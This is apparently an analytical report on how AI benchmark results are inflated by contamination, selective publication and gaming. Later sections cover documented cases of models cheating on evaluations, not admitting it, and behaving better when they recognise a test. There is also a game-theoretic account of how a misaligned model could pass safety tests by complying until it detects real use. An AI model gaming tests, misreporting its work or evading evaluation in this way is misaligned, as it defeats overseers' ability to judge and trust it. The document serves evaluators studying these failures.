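In Frankel and Kartik's model, showing results to more people can leave the original audience worse informed. Suppose that only engineers choosing an AI model read a certain benchmark, and that its informativeness is 61 per cent. Then investors start to read it too, and labs value their good opinion as much as the engineers'. The stakes double, so labs game the benchmark more and differ more in how much they game it. Informativeness falls to 47 per cent for everyone. The investors are better informed, since they previously knew nothing, but the engineers are worse informed, even though neither the test nor their own behaviour has changed.

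Feller and Schäfer find a similar effect in a model of company reports. Managers inflate earnings to impress future employers, and the reports become less useful to investors who are unsure how strong that motive is. The damage shrinks if employers can learn about a manager's talent from another source. An AI benchmark that engineers rely on might be protected in the same way if investors and journalists had another way to judge AI models.

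A wider audience can also bring closer scrutiny, which makes gaming harder. If interest in a test doubles and gaming it becomes twice as hard, k stays the same and the result is as informative as before. This may have happened to a small extent with Chatbot Arena, where the attention that made it worth gaming also led outsiders to examine Meta's customised entry.

### Ceilings and pass marks

Readers can lose information even if all labs are equally keen to game and everyone knows it. Suppose five models would score 80, 86, 93, 96 and 99 out of 100 without gaming, and every lab tries to add eight points. Because the scale stops at 100, the published scores are 88, 94, 100, 100 and 100. A reader who subtracts eight points gets the first two right but can't rank the other three. Without gaming, the reader could have ranked all five. In their slides, Frankel and Kartik treat such a limit on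 the scale as a separate source of information loss.

A pass mark creates a similar problem in the middle of the scale. Suppose the pass mark is 70, a pass is worth 5 points of reputation, and luck plays no part. With a k of 10, gaming by g points has a downside of g²/20, so a lab will inflate its score by up to 10 points to pass. Every lab with an honest score between 60 and 70 therefore inflates it to exactly 70. Gaming isn't worthwhile for labs below 60, and labs above 70 already pass. A reader who sees a 70 knows only that the honest score was somewhere from 60 to 70, and a reader who sees only the word "pass" knows just that it was at least 60. First place on a leaderboard has a similar effect.

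Safety results often come as a pass or a fail, and gaming can remove nearly all the information a pass carries. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and that a fairly good test passes 95 per cent of the safe models and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. If nobody games the test, 760 safe models and 60 unsafe ones pass, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20 per cent to 7 per cent.

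Now suppose that labs game 160 of the 200 unsafe models, and that the gamed models pass as often as safe ones do. Then 152 of the gamed models pass, as do 12 of the other 40 unsafe ones. The models that pass are now 164 unsafe ones and the same 760 safe ones, so 18 per cent of them are unsafe. Before seeing the result, the reader already put the chance that a model was unsafe at 20 per cent, so a pass carries almost no information.

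The reader in this example knows exactly how many models the labs have gamed and has already allowed for that. The reader can't correct a pass by subtracting points, and can only believe it less. An honest lab with a safe model gets the same verdict of 18 per cent, because its pass looks the same as the other 923.

Repeating the test does not help much if the lab has gamed it. If nobody games and luck is independent each time, a second pass lowers the chance from 7 per cent to about 2. With gaming, a second pass lowers it only from 18 to 17 per cent, because a model the lab has prepared for the test passes it again. A different test helps only if the lab's preparation for the first doesn't carry over to it.

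A fail remains useful. With gaming, 40 safe models and 36 unsafe ones fail, so a fail raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 20 to 47 per cent. Without gaming, a fail would have raised that chance to 78 per cent. This supports the interviewees who gave more weight to a bad result than to a good one.

### When preparation goes with quality

In the cases so far, gaming has either been unrelated to quality or, as with the pass mark, been most common where quality is poor. But the labs with the best models may also be the best at preparing for tests. Economists have long known that gaming can be harmless in that case. In the kind of model that Michael Spence introduced in 1973, candidates differ only in quality, and better candidates can raise their results more easily, so they raise them further. Frankel and Kartik (2021) explain in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that an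 observer can then work out each candidate's quality exactly. The paper's main advice, to commit in advance to giving results less weight, is for cases where the observer can't do this.

Frankel and Kartik also give a formula for cases where gaming and quality are only partly correlated. With the noise from the worked example, and k at an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, the test removes 61 per cent of the reader's uncertainty if k and quality are unrelated, 77 per cent if their correlation is 0.5, and 91 per cent if they are perfectly correlated. The last figure is higher than the 80 per cent the test would remove if nobody gamed, because gaming then widens the gap between good and bad labs' scores while the effect of luck stays the same.

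In this example, gaming makes scores more informative only if the correlation between quality and keenness to game exceeds about 0.6. That threshold rises towards 0.9 as stakes grow, because scores then depend almost entirely on gaming. If weaker labs are keener to game, with a correlation of −0.5, informativeness drops to 44 per cent. This could easily happen, since a lab with a disappointing model has the strongest reason to hide its quality. In extreme cases, a higher score would be a sign of lower quality.

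### The Brazilian exam

In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) tested these ideas on Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM. The government created it in 1998 to publish information on how well schools were doing. In 2009 the education ministry redesigned it so that universities could use it for admissions. Brazil's federal universities, which are free and prestigious, had set their own entrance exams until then. Some switched to the ENEM at once, and others took five years or more.

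Many final-year pupils took the ENEM anyway, because the results were used to assess their school. About 81 per cent of students at federal universities come from the state where they study, so the exam mattered far more to pupils in states where universities had switched. The researchers compared the change in results as each state switched with the change in states that had not yet switched. They followed 2.5 million pupils at 3,276 schools that took part consistently, and found no sign that the switch changed who sat the exam or which schools pupils attended.

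Higher stakes widened the score gap between rich and poor. If a state's federal universities went from admitting nobody through the ENEM to admitting everybody that way, the gap between private and public schools grew by 0.11 standard deviations, or 9 per cent, because private pupils improved while public pupils' scores stayed about the same. For private schools that taught a test-preparation company's curriculum, the gap grew by 0.18 standard deviations. With the extra points, a private pupil who would previously have just qualified for a typical degree course could get into one eight percentile places more selective.

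When the researchers linked about 1.3 million of the pupils to university records, they found that high-stakes scores predicted success better than lower-stakes scores, the opposite of what a critic of exams would expect. The correlation between a pupil's score and staying at university for three years rose by 0.033, from 0.142, and the correlation with finishing a degree within five years rose by 0.044, from 0.071. High-stakes scores were also better at predicting which students on the same course would finish, so the improvement didn't come only from high scorers getting into better courses. The results for wages were inconclusive because few of the pupils had started work, and those who had were early in their careers.

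These gains are large in relative terms, but the signal is still very weak. Informativeness, which this report defines as the square of the correlation, rose from about 2 to 3 per cent for predicting whether students stay three years. Some of the estimates are also fragile because Brazil has only 27 states. Under a stricter test suited to so few, the overall improvement in predicting degrees within five years could be due to chance, although the improvement among students on the same course holds up.

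Much of the added information concerned pupils' backgrounds. Private-school pupils prepare more and also do better at university, partly because their families can support them. When Reyes and colleagues compared pupils of similar income, race and parental education, the gain in predicting three-year persistence shrank by 37 per cent. Among pupils from the same school, it almost vanished. Higher stakes therefore help an admissions office that sees only the score, since it can indirectly learn that someone went to a good school, much more than an office that already knows the school.

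The preparation seems to have been broad. The gap between private and public pupils widened on 29 of the 30 maths skills the exam covers, and tended to widen most on the skills that best predicted success at university. It widened no more on maths questions containing keywords from a popular study guide than on the others (2.1 percentage points against 2.6). Drilling on a few predictable tricks would have widened the gap more on the keyword questions.

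According to the researchers, extra preparation makes scores follow success more closely if the people who prepare most would have succeeded anyway, because they are able, hard-working or well supported. It also does so if preparing teaches them something they can use later. If neither is true, preparation only adds variation to scores that is unrelated to success, as gaming did when k and quality were unrelated.

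Other research on schools is less encouraging. Reyes and colleagues cite studies in which teachers facing high-stakes tests taught narrow skills, neglected some pupils or cheated, and in which gains on the high-stakes test didn't always appear on another test. Those studies are mostly about teachers pressed to raise their pupils' scores, whereas the Brazilian pupils were competing for their own places. The Brazilian study is, by its own account, the first in this literature to compare high-stakes and low-stakes scores using pupils' outcomes years later.

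### What would make an AI test resemble the Brazilian exam

The ENEM asks new questions every year, so pupils couldn't memorise the answers and had to learn the material. When a public benchmark's questions have been online for years, a model can get a high score more easily by memorising the answers. Training on the test task is closer to what the Brazilian pupils did, if the task covers most of what users want. A lab that improves its model's general programming ability to do well on a varied set of new programming problems has probably also improved its product.

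The switch in Brazil also redirected existing preparation. Pupils who wanted to attend a federal university had been studying for its own entrance exam, and the ministry had designed the new ENEM to follow the school curriculum more closely than many of those exams did. The comparison is therefore between an exam that pupils prepared for and one they partly neglected while preparing for another. Scores on a neglected AI test can mislead for a similar reason. A model that has no experience with the test's format may fail for lack of practice, so its score is a poor guide to what it could do.

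The labs that prepare best for a benchmark may also have the best models, but this is hard to establish. Large labs have more money for both preparation and development, and the skills needed to tune a model to a benchmark overlap with those needed to make it useful. Private testing on Chatbot Arena provides mixed evidence. The companies that did a lot of it were large and capable, but they included Meta, whose Llama 4 results were disputed.

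Of all AI evaluations, safety tests are the least like the Brazilian exam. A pupil who studies for an exam usually learns something, but a model does not become safer by learning to recognise a safety test and behave well during it. A lab with a safe model has little to gain from gaming the test, so labs will mostly game it for models that would otherwise fail.

### Questions to put to a result

A reader who wants to know which of these cases applies can ask:

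- Do labs game this test by different amounts, and can outsiders see which ones do? If all labs had the same opportunities, subtracting a typical amount may be enough. If only some had early access to the questions, private trial runs or money riding on the result, even the order of the scores is doubtful.
- Is there room above the best scores? If several models are near the maximum, the test can still identify weak models but not the best one.
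- How many bad models fail? A pass means something only if unsafe models, including ones that someone has prepared for the test, pass much less often than safe ones. An evaluator who has never tried the test on a model known to be unsafe can't answer this.
- Who else has started to act on the result? A benchmark that was reliable when only researchers read it may have become less so once investors or regulators did, even if nobody changed a question.
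- Would the preparation that raises this score also improve what the reader cares about? The best evidence is a comparison of past scores with later performance in use, as in Brazil. Failing that, a reader can check whether models that improved on this test also improved on new questions about the same subject.

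## Estimating how far a benchmark score is inflated

A reader who wants to allow for gaming needs to know how much labs inflate a score on average and how much the inflation varies between labs. Nobody can observe either number directly, because labs don't publish the score they would have got without gaming. Researchers can estimate them in five ways: write a second version of the test, look for the original questions in training data or in what models can recite, give every model the same preparation, count labs' unpublished attempts, or read the records of what a model did during the test. Each method detects only some kinds of gaming.

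### Writing a twin of the test

A twin test consists of new questions of the same type and difficulty as those in a public test. A model that has learned the subject should do about equally well on both, but one that has memorised the public questions should do worse on the twin. The drop is an estimate of how far its public score is inflated.

The best-known early twin benchmark is GSM1k, a set of about a thousand school maths problems that researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match the public benchmark GSM8K. Some models scored several points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the leading models' scores fell only slightly.

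A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) analyzed the answers of 47 publicly released models to four benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a passage). The models had answered the original questions, paraphrases of them and newly written equivalents. The rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation between the rankings on the original and newly written questions was 0.972.

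Such a result could mean that the method can't detect memorisation, so Xiao and Cheng also tested it on copies of a small model, Llama 2, that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Copies trained on the test questions scored 19 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after correcting for an untouched Llama 2's scores on both. Copies trained only on the legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage. On a GSM8K leaderboard, two of the contaminated copies fell 10 and 17 places when the paraphrases replaced the originals.

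The public models differed far less. Their median gain from the original wording was no larger than that of untouched Llama 2, and 95 per cent of the gains were 3.5 points or less. The largest gain was 16 points, by Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

This is better evidence about rankings than about the level of scores. Xiao and Cheng measured every model against Llama 2, so they would not have detected any inflation that Llama 2 shared with the others. All the models also date from 2024 or earlier.

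A twin can mislead in other ways. Rewording HellaSwag made its questions harder, so even uncontaminated models lost about 21 points, a drop that could be mistaken for a sign of contamination. Paraphrased questions also can't detect that a model trained on paraphrases, but newly written questions can. No twin can detect training on the test task, because practice with a type of question raises the score on both versions.

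Suppose five labs score 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 points lower on a twin test than on the public test. The average inflation is 5 points, with a standard deviation of about 4. For these five labs, a reader can ignore the public scores and use the twin scores. For a sixth lab that has taken only the public test, the reader can subtract the average of 5 points. But if the sixth lab's score is inflated by 1 point, like the first lab's, the corrected score will be 4 points too low, and if it is inflated by 10, like the last lab's, the corrected score will be 5 points too high. Two equally good labs could therefore end up 9 points apart after the correction.

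In the worked example, the score removed 80 per cent of the reader's uncertainty when every lab gamed equally. If inflation varies between labs with a standard deviation of 4 points, this falls to 100/(100 + 25 + 16), or 71 per cent. Xiao and Cheng's figures suggest a standard deviation nearer 2 points, which would lower it only to 78 per cent, so a careful reader loses little information to memorised questions on the older benchmarks.

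Chance accounts for part of any measured spread. If both versions have 1,000 questions and scores are near 80 per cent, chance alone makes the drops vary by about 1.8 points. The labs whose scores dropped by 1, 2 and 3 points may not have gamed the benchmark.

### Looking for test questions in training data

Searching existing text for a benchmark's questions by computer is much faster than writing good new ones. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a search tool for very large collections of text. In DCLM-baseline, a public training set drawn from a decade of web crawls, the tool found 27.7 per cent of MMLU's entries and about a third of ARC's. It found 17 times as many entries from the harder part of ARC in DCLM-baseline as in the Pile, a collection that ends in 2020.

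These figures measure exposure, but a model may have read a question without remembering it. Outsiders can search only public collections, and the leading labs don't publish their training data. But the labs all train on much the same web text, so accidental exposure probably inflates their scores by similar amounts. That would fit the stable rankings Xiao and Cheng found.

Deliberate contamination can raise benchmark scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. One copy trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3 per cent on those benchmarks, against 42.5 for the clean copy. The gain ranged from nothing on one maths contest to 18 points on another.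 A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2 per cent, but the contaminated copy still beat it on two of the six benchmarks.

### Asking models to recite the test

When the training data is secret, a researcher can check whether a model recites the test. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and found that some base models reproduced complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When they gave no credit for the leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

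Xiao and Cheng's rankings hardly changed, and their result probably differs from Qin and colleagues' for two reasons. Qin and colleagues studied recent releases and argue that leakage has become much worse. They also used a harsh correction. Suppose a model can recite 20 of a test's 100 questions and would have solved 14 of them anyway. Giving no credit for those 20 can lower its score by 20 points, although leakage raised it by only 6.

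Recitation was one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The benchmark, which OpenAI published in August 2024, was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. The model writes a fix, and the evaluator runs tests that the model can't see.

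One reason was flawed tasks, a problem unrelated to gaming. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Many of the hidden tests required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected fixes that worked. These flaws lower honest scores. With 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks nearly unsolvable, a model that relied only on the task descriptions could hardly score much above 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

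A model that has memorized the original fix can also supply the unstated detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned the software's release notes. If it solved all 31 through memorization, that added about six points to its score.

To find out whether other labs' models had the same advantage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Gemini needed only a task's identification number. All three scores may therefore be inflated, but readers can't tell whether one is inflated more than the others because OpenAI doesn't report for how many tasks each model could do this.

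OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew that advice five months later. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, and others require something the model can only guess or remember. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. By OpenAI's lower count, 200 tasks are broken, so a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 72.6 per cent. At least 7.7 points of the top score therefore came from broken tasks.

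In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either case, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores. He also quotes footnotes in which OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged signs of memorisation in coding benchmarks whose scores they continued to report.

The most useful evidence in the dispute over OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath would be a comparison of o3's scores on problems that OpenAI could see and equally hard ones that it could not. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's access raised o3's score. Outsiders can't search OpenAI's training data for the problems, and testing whether o3 can recite them would not settle the question. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, anyone who had seen the problems could have chosen other training material that suited them, and a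 model trained that way would not have memorized the problems themselves.

### Giving every model the same preparation

An evaluator can detect training on the test task, which twins and searches both miss, by giving every model the same practice and testing them again. Suppose one model scores 70 and another 62, and after identical training on similar questions they score 73 and 72. Unequal preparation accounted for seven points of the original eight-point gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who regard such preparation as legitimate, use this method to compare older and newer models. The method can also be used to correct for unequal preparation, a remedy known as tune-before-test.

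The method doesn't remove answers that a model has memorised, so a contaminated model keeps that advantage. The evaluator must also be able to train the models, and labs with closed models seldom give outsiders enough access.

### Counting unpublished attempts

A lab that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. To estimate how much luck inflated the score, a reader needs to know how many versions the lab tested and how much scores vary by chance. For most benchmarks, outsiders can't know how many versions were tested, because labs run the tests on their own computers. Chatbot Arena is an exception because the public has to rate every version.

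Singh and colleagues collected a sample of the site's contests between January and March 2025 and identified the companies behind the unnamed models. Besides Meta's 27 versions, they found 10 from Google, one from Reka, a small company, and none from university labs. They call this a conservative count. Meta had 16 more versions on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks.

If 27 versions are equally good and the noise in their scores follows a bell curve, the best will score about two standard deviations above the average. In Singh and colleagues' trial with two identical copies of a model, each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If that is the usual 95 per cent margin, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of the 27 versions would gain about 22. The two copies scored 17 points apart, with four other models between them, so a gain of 22 points could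 move a model up several places.

Singh et al. and Arena disagree sharply about the size of this effect. We can work out how much noise each side's figure implies by dividing the figure by how many standard deviations above average the best of that many attempts should score.

| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | Standard deviation this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of their results | 10 | about 100 | 65 |
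| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | about 50 | 27 |
| Margin of error of the identical copies | 27 | about 22 | 11 |
| Arena's simulation, after 3,000 votes | 50 | about 11 | 5 |

The first two figures come from the same simulation but are inconsistent. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread themselves and that it is unrelated to the site's real votes. The objection is sound as it applies to luck, because a spread of 27 or 65 points is much larger than the margins of error allow.

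But versions of a model also differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If true quality and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will score about 28 points above the average, and half of that lead will come from real quality. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena makes this distinction and argues that helping a lab find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which they had considered releasing. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between, and luck alone would rarely produce such a gap.

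Luck inflates a score less as new votes come in. Arena said that if a lab had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the lab's score "provisional" until it had collected another 2,000 votes after release. Arena's first response disappointed Willison, who thought it avoided the main point. A lab that can quietly withdraw its weaker versions has a reason to game the ranking, and the public never sees the scores that would show how consistently the lab builds good models.

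New votes don't help estimate the inflation if the lab has tuned its entry to what voters like. Meta's customised Llama 4 entry, Maverick, rose to second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025. According to the news story *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because the version available to them seemed no better than lower-ranked models. Another 2,000 votes might well have confirmed the high score, because voters preferred the customised version. Measuring the inflation would require entering the released model separately and comparing the two scores.

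Another experiment by Singh and colleagues indicates how much this kind of tuning can raise a score. They trained a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar requests. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent lifted the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that an AI judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't carry over to a site where people vote. That is a fair reason not to apply the same figure to Chatbot Arena, but the model still gained much more on ArenaHard than on other tasks.

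### Reading the records of what models did

When the model itself cheats, the evidence is in the log of its actions. In the review mentioned earlier, CAISI used an AI tool to search its old logs and had people confirm every successful case. o4-mini successfully cheated on five of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the bug, which added one percentage point to its score. OpenAI's o3 passed two tasks by looking up how the software's developers had later fixed the problem. The review found no successful cheating on this benchmark by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528.

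Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. On a set of 40 hacking challenges, all 14 models that CAISI examined tried at least once to guess the secret answer, and none succeeded. Cheating succeeded more often on a benchmark of 15 software vulnerabilities, where several models found the same loopholes. On a benchmark that small, each success accounts for almost seven percentage points of a model's score.

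Loopholes also distort comparisons between models. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, observes that loopholes penalise models that stick to what the evaluator intended. Those models are in the same position as the honest lab in the worked example.

Britain's AISI looked for attempts by models to game its own tests of hacking ability. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI describes these rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the logs may have missed some cases.

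This doesn't justify subtracting 14 points from GPT-5.4's score, because many attempts to cheat fail and AISI's staff look for the successful ones by hand. But AISI says cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

An evaluator also can't save time by asking the model whether it cheated. The models in AISI's study didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. In 40 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, it contained no sign of the forbidden action.

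*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure the tendency to cheat across many kinds of work. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, but includes a clue to a shortcut where the model can find it. In one task, a model has to use visual details to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image file points to another file containing the coordinates. The model is counted as cheating if it tries to read the coordinates, but not if it only notices the clue.

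The rates in September 2026, averaged over ten task categories, ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were both near 46 per cent. These rates are far higher than AISI's, partly because the researchers deliberately included easy opportunities to game the tasks. They measure how readily a model takes such opportunities, and an ordinary benchmark may offer few of them.

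Cheating rates also depend on the software a model works through. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42 per cent of cases with Meta's own software and in 97 per cent with a general-purpose alternative. An evaluator who tests a model in one setting can't assume it will cheat equally often in another.

The rates differ so much that no single deduction would suit every model. Reading the logs is laborious, but it lets an evaluator correct each score separately.

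### Whether newer models cheat less

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more depends on which models one compares. Phan and colleagues gave some of the same tasks to two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both cheated less than the newer GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found. NIST cites an earlier study that used impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. AISI, by contrast, found no clear trend with capability, and attributes much of the variation to how labs train their models.

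Some of the latest models cheat much less than their immediate predecessors. Across nine categories of Phan and colleagues' benchmark, excluding flattery, Claude Opus 5 cheated 49 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 11 per cent. A tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 tests models in 25 scenarios with opportunities to cheat. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also a recent model, cheated in 62.8 per cent, so recent models evidently do not all have low rates.

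Rates from different tests are hard to combine. GPT-6 Astra's 47 per cent in September and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent in December come from different sets of tasks, so the difference can't be read as an improvement of 46 points. Opus 5.5 scored 11 per cent on Phan and colleagues' benchmark, but about 30 per cent on one that peralice describes in the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026).

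The same post compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in a single environment. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 per cent. When the author added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, Fable 5.1 still cheated in 53 per cent of runs, but Fable 5.2 did so in only 7 per cent. The author calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, newer models may cheat less in tests partly because they recognise that they are being evaluated, and they would then cheat more in ordinary work than the tests suggest.

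## Judging a clean safety test when the model may know it is tested

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its lab can report the result truthfully and still mislead its readers and itself. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its "most aligned model to date" on an automated audit of behaviour. An aligned model acts as its developers intend. But Anthropic later reported internal signs, in 32 per cent of the audit's transcripts, that Opus 5 had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made (quoted in cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The audit could look equally good whether Opus 5 behaves well in general or only when it notices a test.

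### Distortion without a dishonest lab

In signal jamming, a lab chooses how much to inflate a result because it expects to gain. But when a model behaves differently in tests, the lab may not have chosen to inflate the result. It may be as misled as its readers, since it relies on the same tests to judge whether the model is ready for release.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of behaviour that changes during a test, both with and without intent. Volkswagen deliberately cheated emissions tests by selling diesel cars with software that detected a test and temporarily cut emissions. Something similar happened without intent in an experiment with simulated organisms. The researchers wanted to weed out organisms that copied themselves quickly, so they checked the copying rate during particular periods. The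 organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly during those periods and quickly at all other times, because the checks removed only those that were fast when checked.

Training could shape an AI model similarly if the lab corrects bad behaviour only where it can see it. Remedies aimed at the lab's motives, such as lower stakes or fines for false claims, then have little effect. They give a lab less reason to inflate a result, but here the lab's claim is true.

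### When a pass is informative

Kovařík and colleagues describe testing as a game between an evaluator and a model that may be misaligned. The evaluator tests one copy of the model, sees whether it complies or misbehaves, and decides whether to deploy a second copy in the real world. If the evaluator doesn't deploy the model, both sides get 0. If a misaligned model is deployed and misbehaves, it gains 1 and the evaluator loses 1. The argument doesn't require the model to have real desires, only to act as if it were pursuing these payoffs.

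The outcome depends on whether the model can tell a test from real use. In the paper's main example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 tasks only if no test reveals a security hole. There is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned and prefers to write code with such holes.

A misaligned model that recognises every test can comply in all of them and then write a hole in every real task, so passing 1,000 tests leaves the chance of misalignment at its starting value of 50 per cent. A naive evaluator might instead assume that a misaligned model writes a hole in 1 per cent of tasks, whatever the circumstances. Such a model would almost never pass all 1,000 tests, so the evaluator would lower the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000 after a pass.

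If the model can't tell tests from real tasks, it has to misbehave at the same rate in both. A higher rate does more damage in use but makes the model less likely to pass. For a model that gains only from writing holes, the best rate from its own point of view is about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing and, if it passes, would go on to write about ten holes. A pass lowers the chance that the model is misaligned only to 27 per cent, but the tests also force it to behave well in nearly all of its real work.

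By the same formula, a model does best by never misbehaving if what it gains from being in use while complying is more than about a thousandth of what it gains from a hole. Such a model will always pass, so we can't learn its aims from the tests, but it will also behave well in use.

In practice, models probably fall between these extremes and recognise some situations but not others. The last two rows of the table give illustrative numbers for this case.

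| What the misaligned model does or recognises | Chance that it passes | Security holes if it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| misbehaves in 1% of tasks regardless | 0.004% | 100 | under 1 in 20,000 |
| recognises every test and every real task | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |
| recognises nothing | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| recognises 90% of tests but no real tasks | 37% | 100 | 27% |
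| recognises 1% of real tasks but no tests | 100% | 100 | 50% |

In the fourth row, the model complies whenever it sees a sign of a test, so only the 100 tests without such a sign can catch it. It can misbehave ten times as often in tasks without a sign at the same risk of being caught, and it does ten times the damage. More tests would help if they contained no signs.

In the last row, one real task in a hundred contains something that could not occur in a test. The model's best plan is to comply until it sees such a sign. It would then never misbehave in a test, so running a million tests instead of a thousand would not expose it. Evaluators who check only whether models recognise tests can therefore miss the more dangerous ability to recognise real use.

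All these figures hold only if the company notices every hole in the tests. A model that can introduce holes that its reviewers overlook or attribute to honest mistakes can pass without recognising that it is being tested.

### How often models recognise tests

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases in its testing, the highest current figure. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

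The two figures for Mythos 5.2 measure different things. A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. For Anthropic's figure, an investigator examines each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. Only scores of 6 or more count, and these require a link between the awareness and a concrete choice. A transcript in which the model noticed the test but didn't change what it did should score below 6. As cheema objects, the figure still doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

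A model's comments about tests can also change for reasons that have little to do with awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model mentioned being tested about 30 per cent more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them. Internal readings suggested that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts.

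Models can develop this awareness during training without being trained to spot tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines a stage of o3's training that was meant only to improve the model's abilities. In its written reasoning, the model identified alignment tests as such in 2 per cent of cases at the start of this stage and 20.6 per cent by the end, although the stage included no alignment tests.

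The same researchers looked for metagaming, their term for the broader habit of reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model's actions. In samples of real traffic, they confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's turns. The model did not show awareness that it was in real use in any of these cases. That is mildly reassuring about the last row of the table, but the researchers could count only what the models wrote down.

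*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a Neo Research finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

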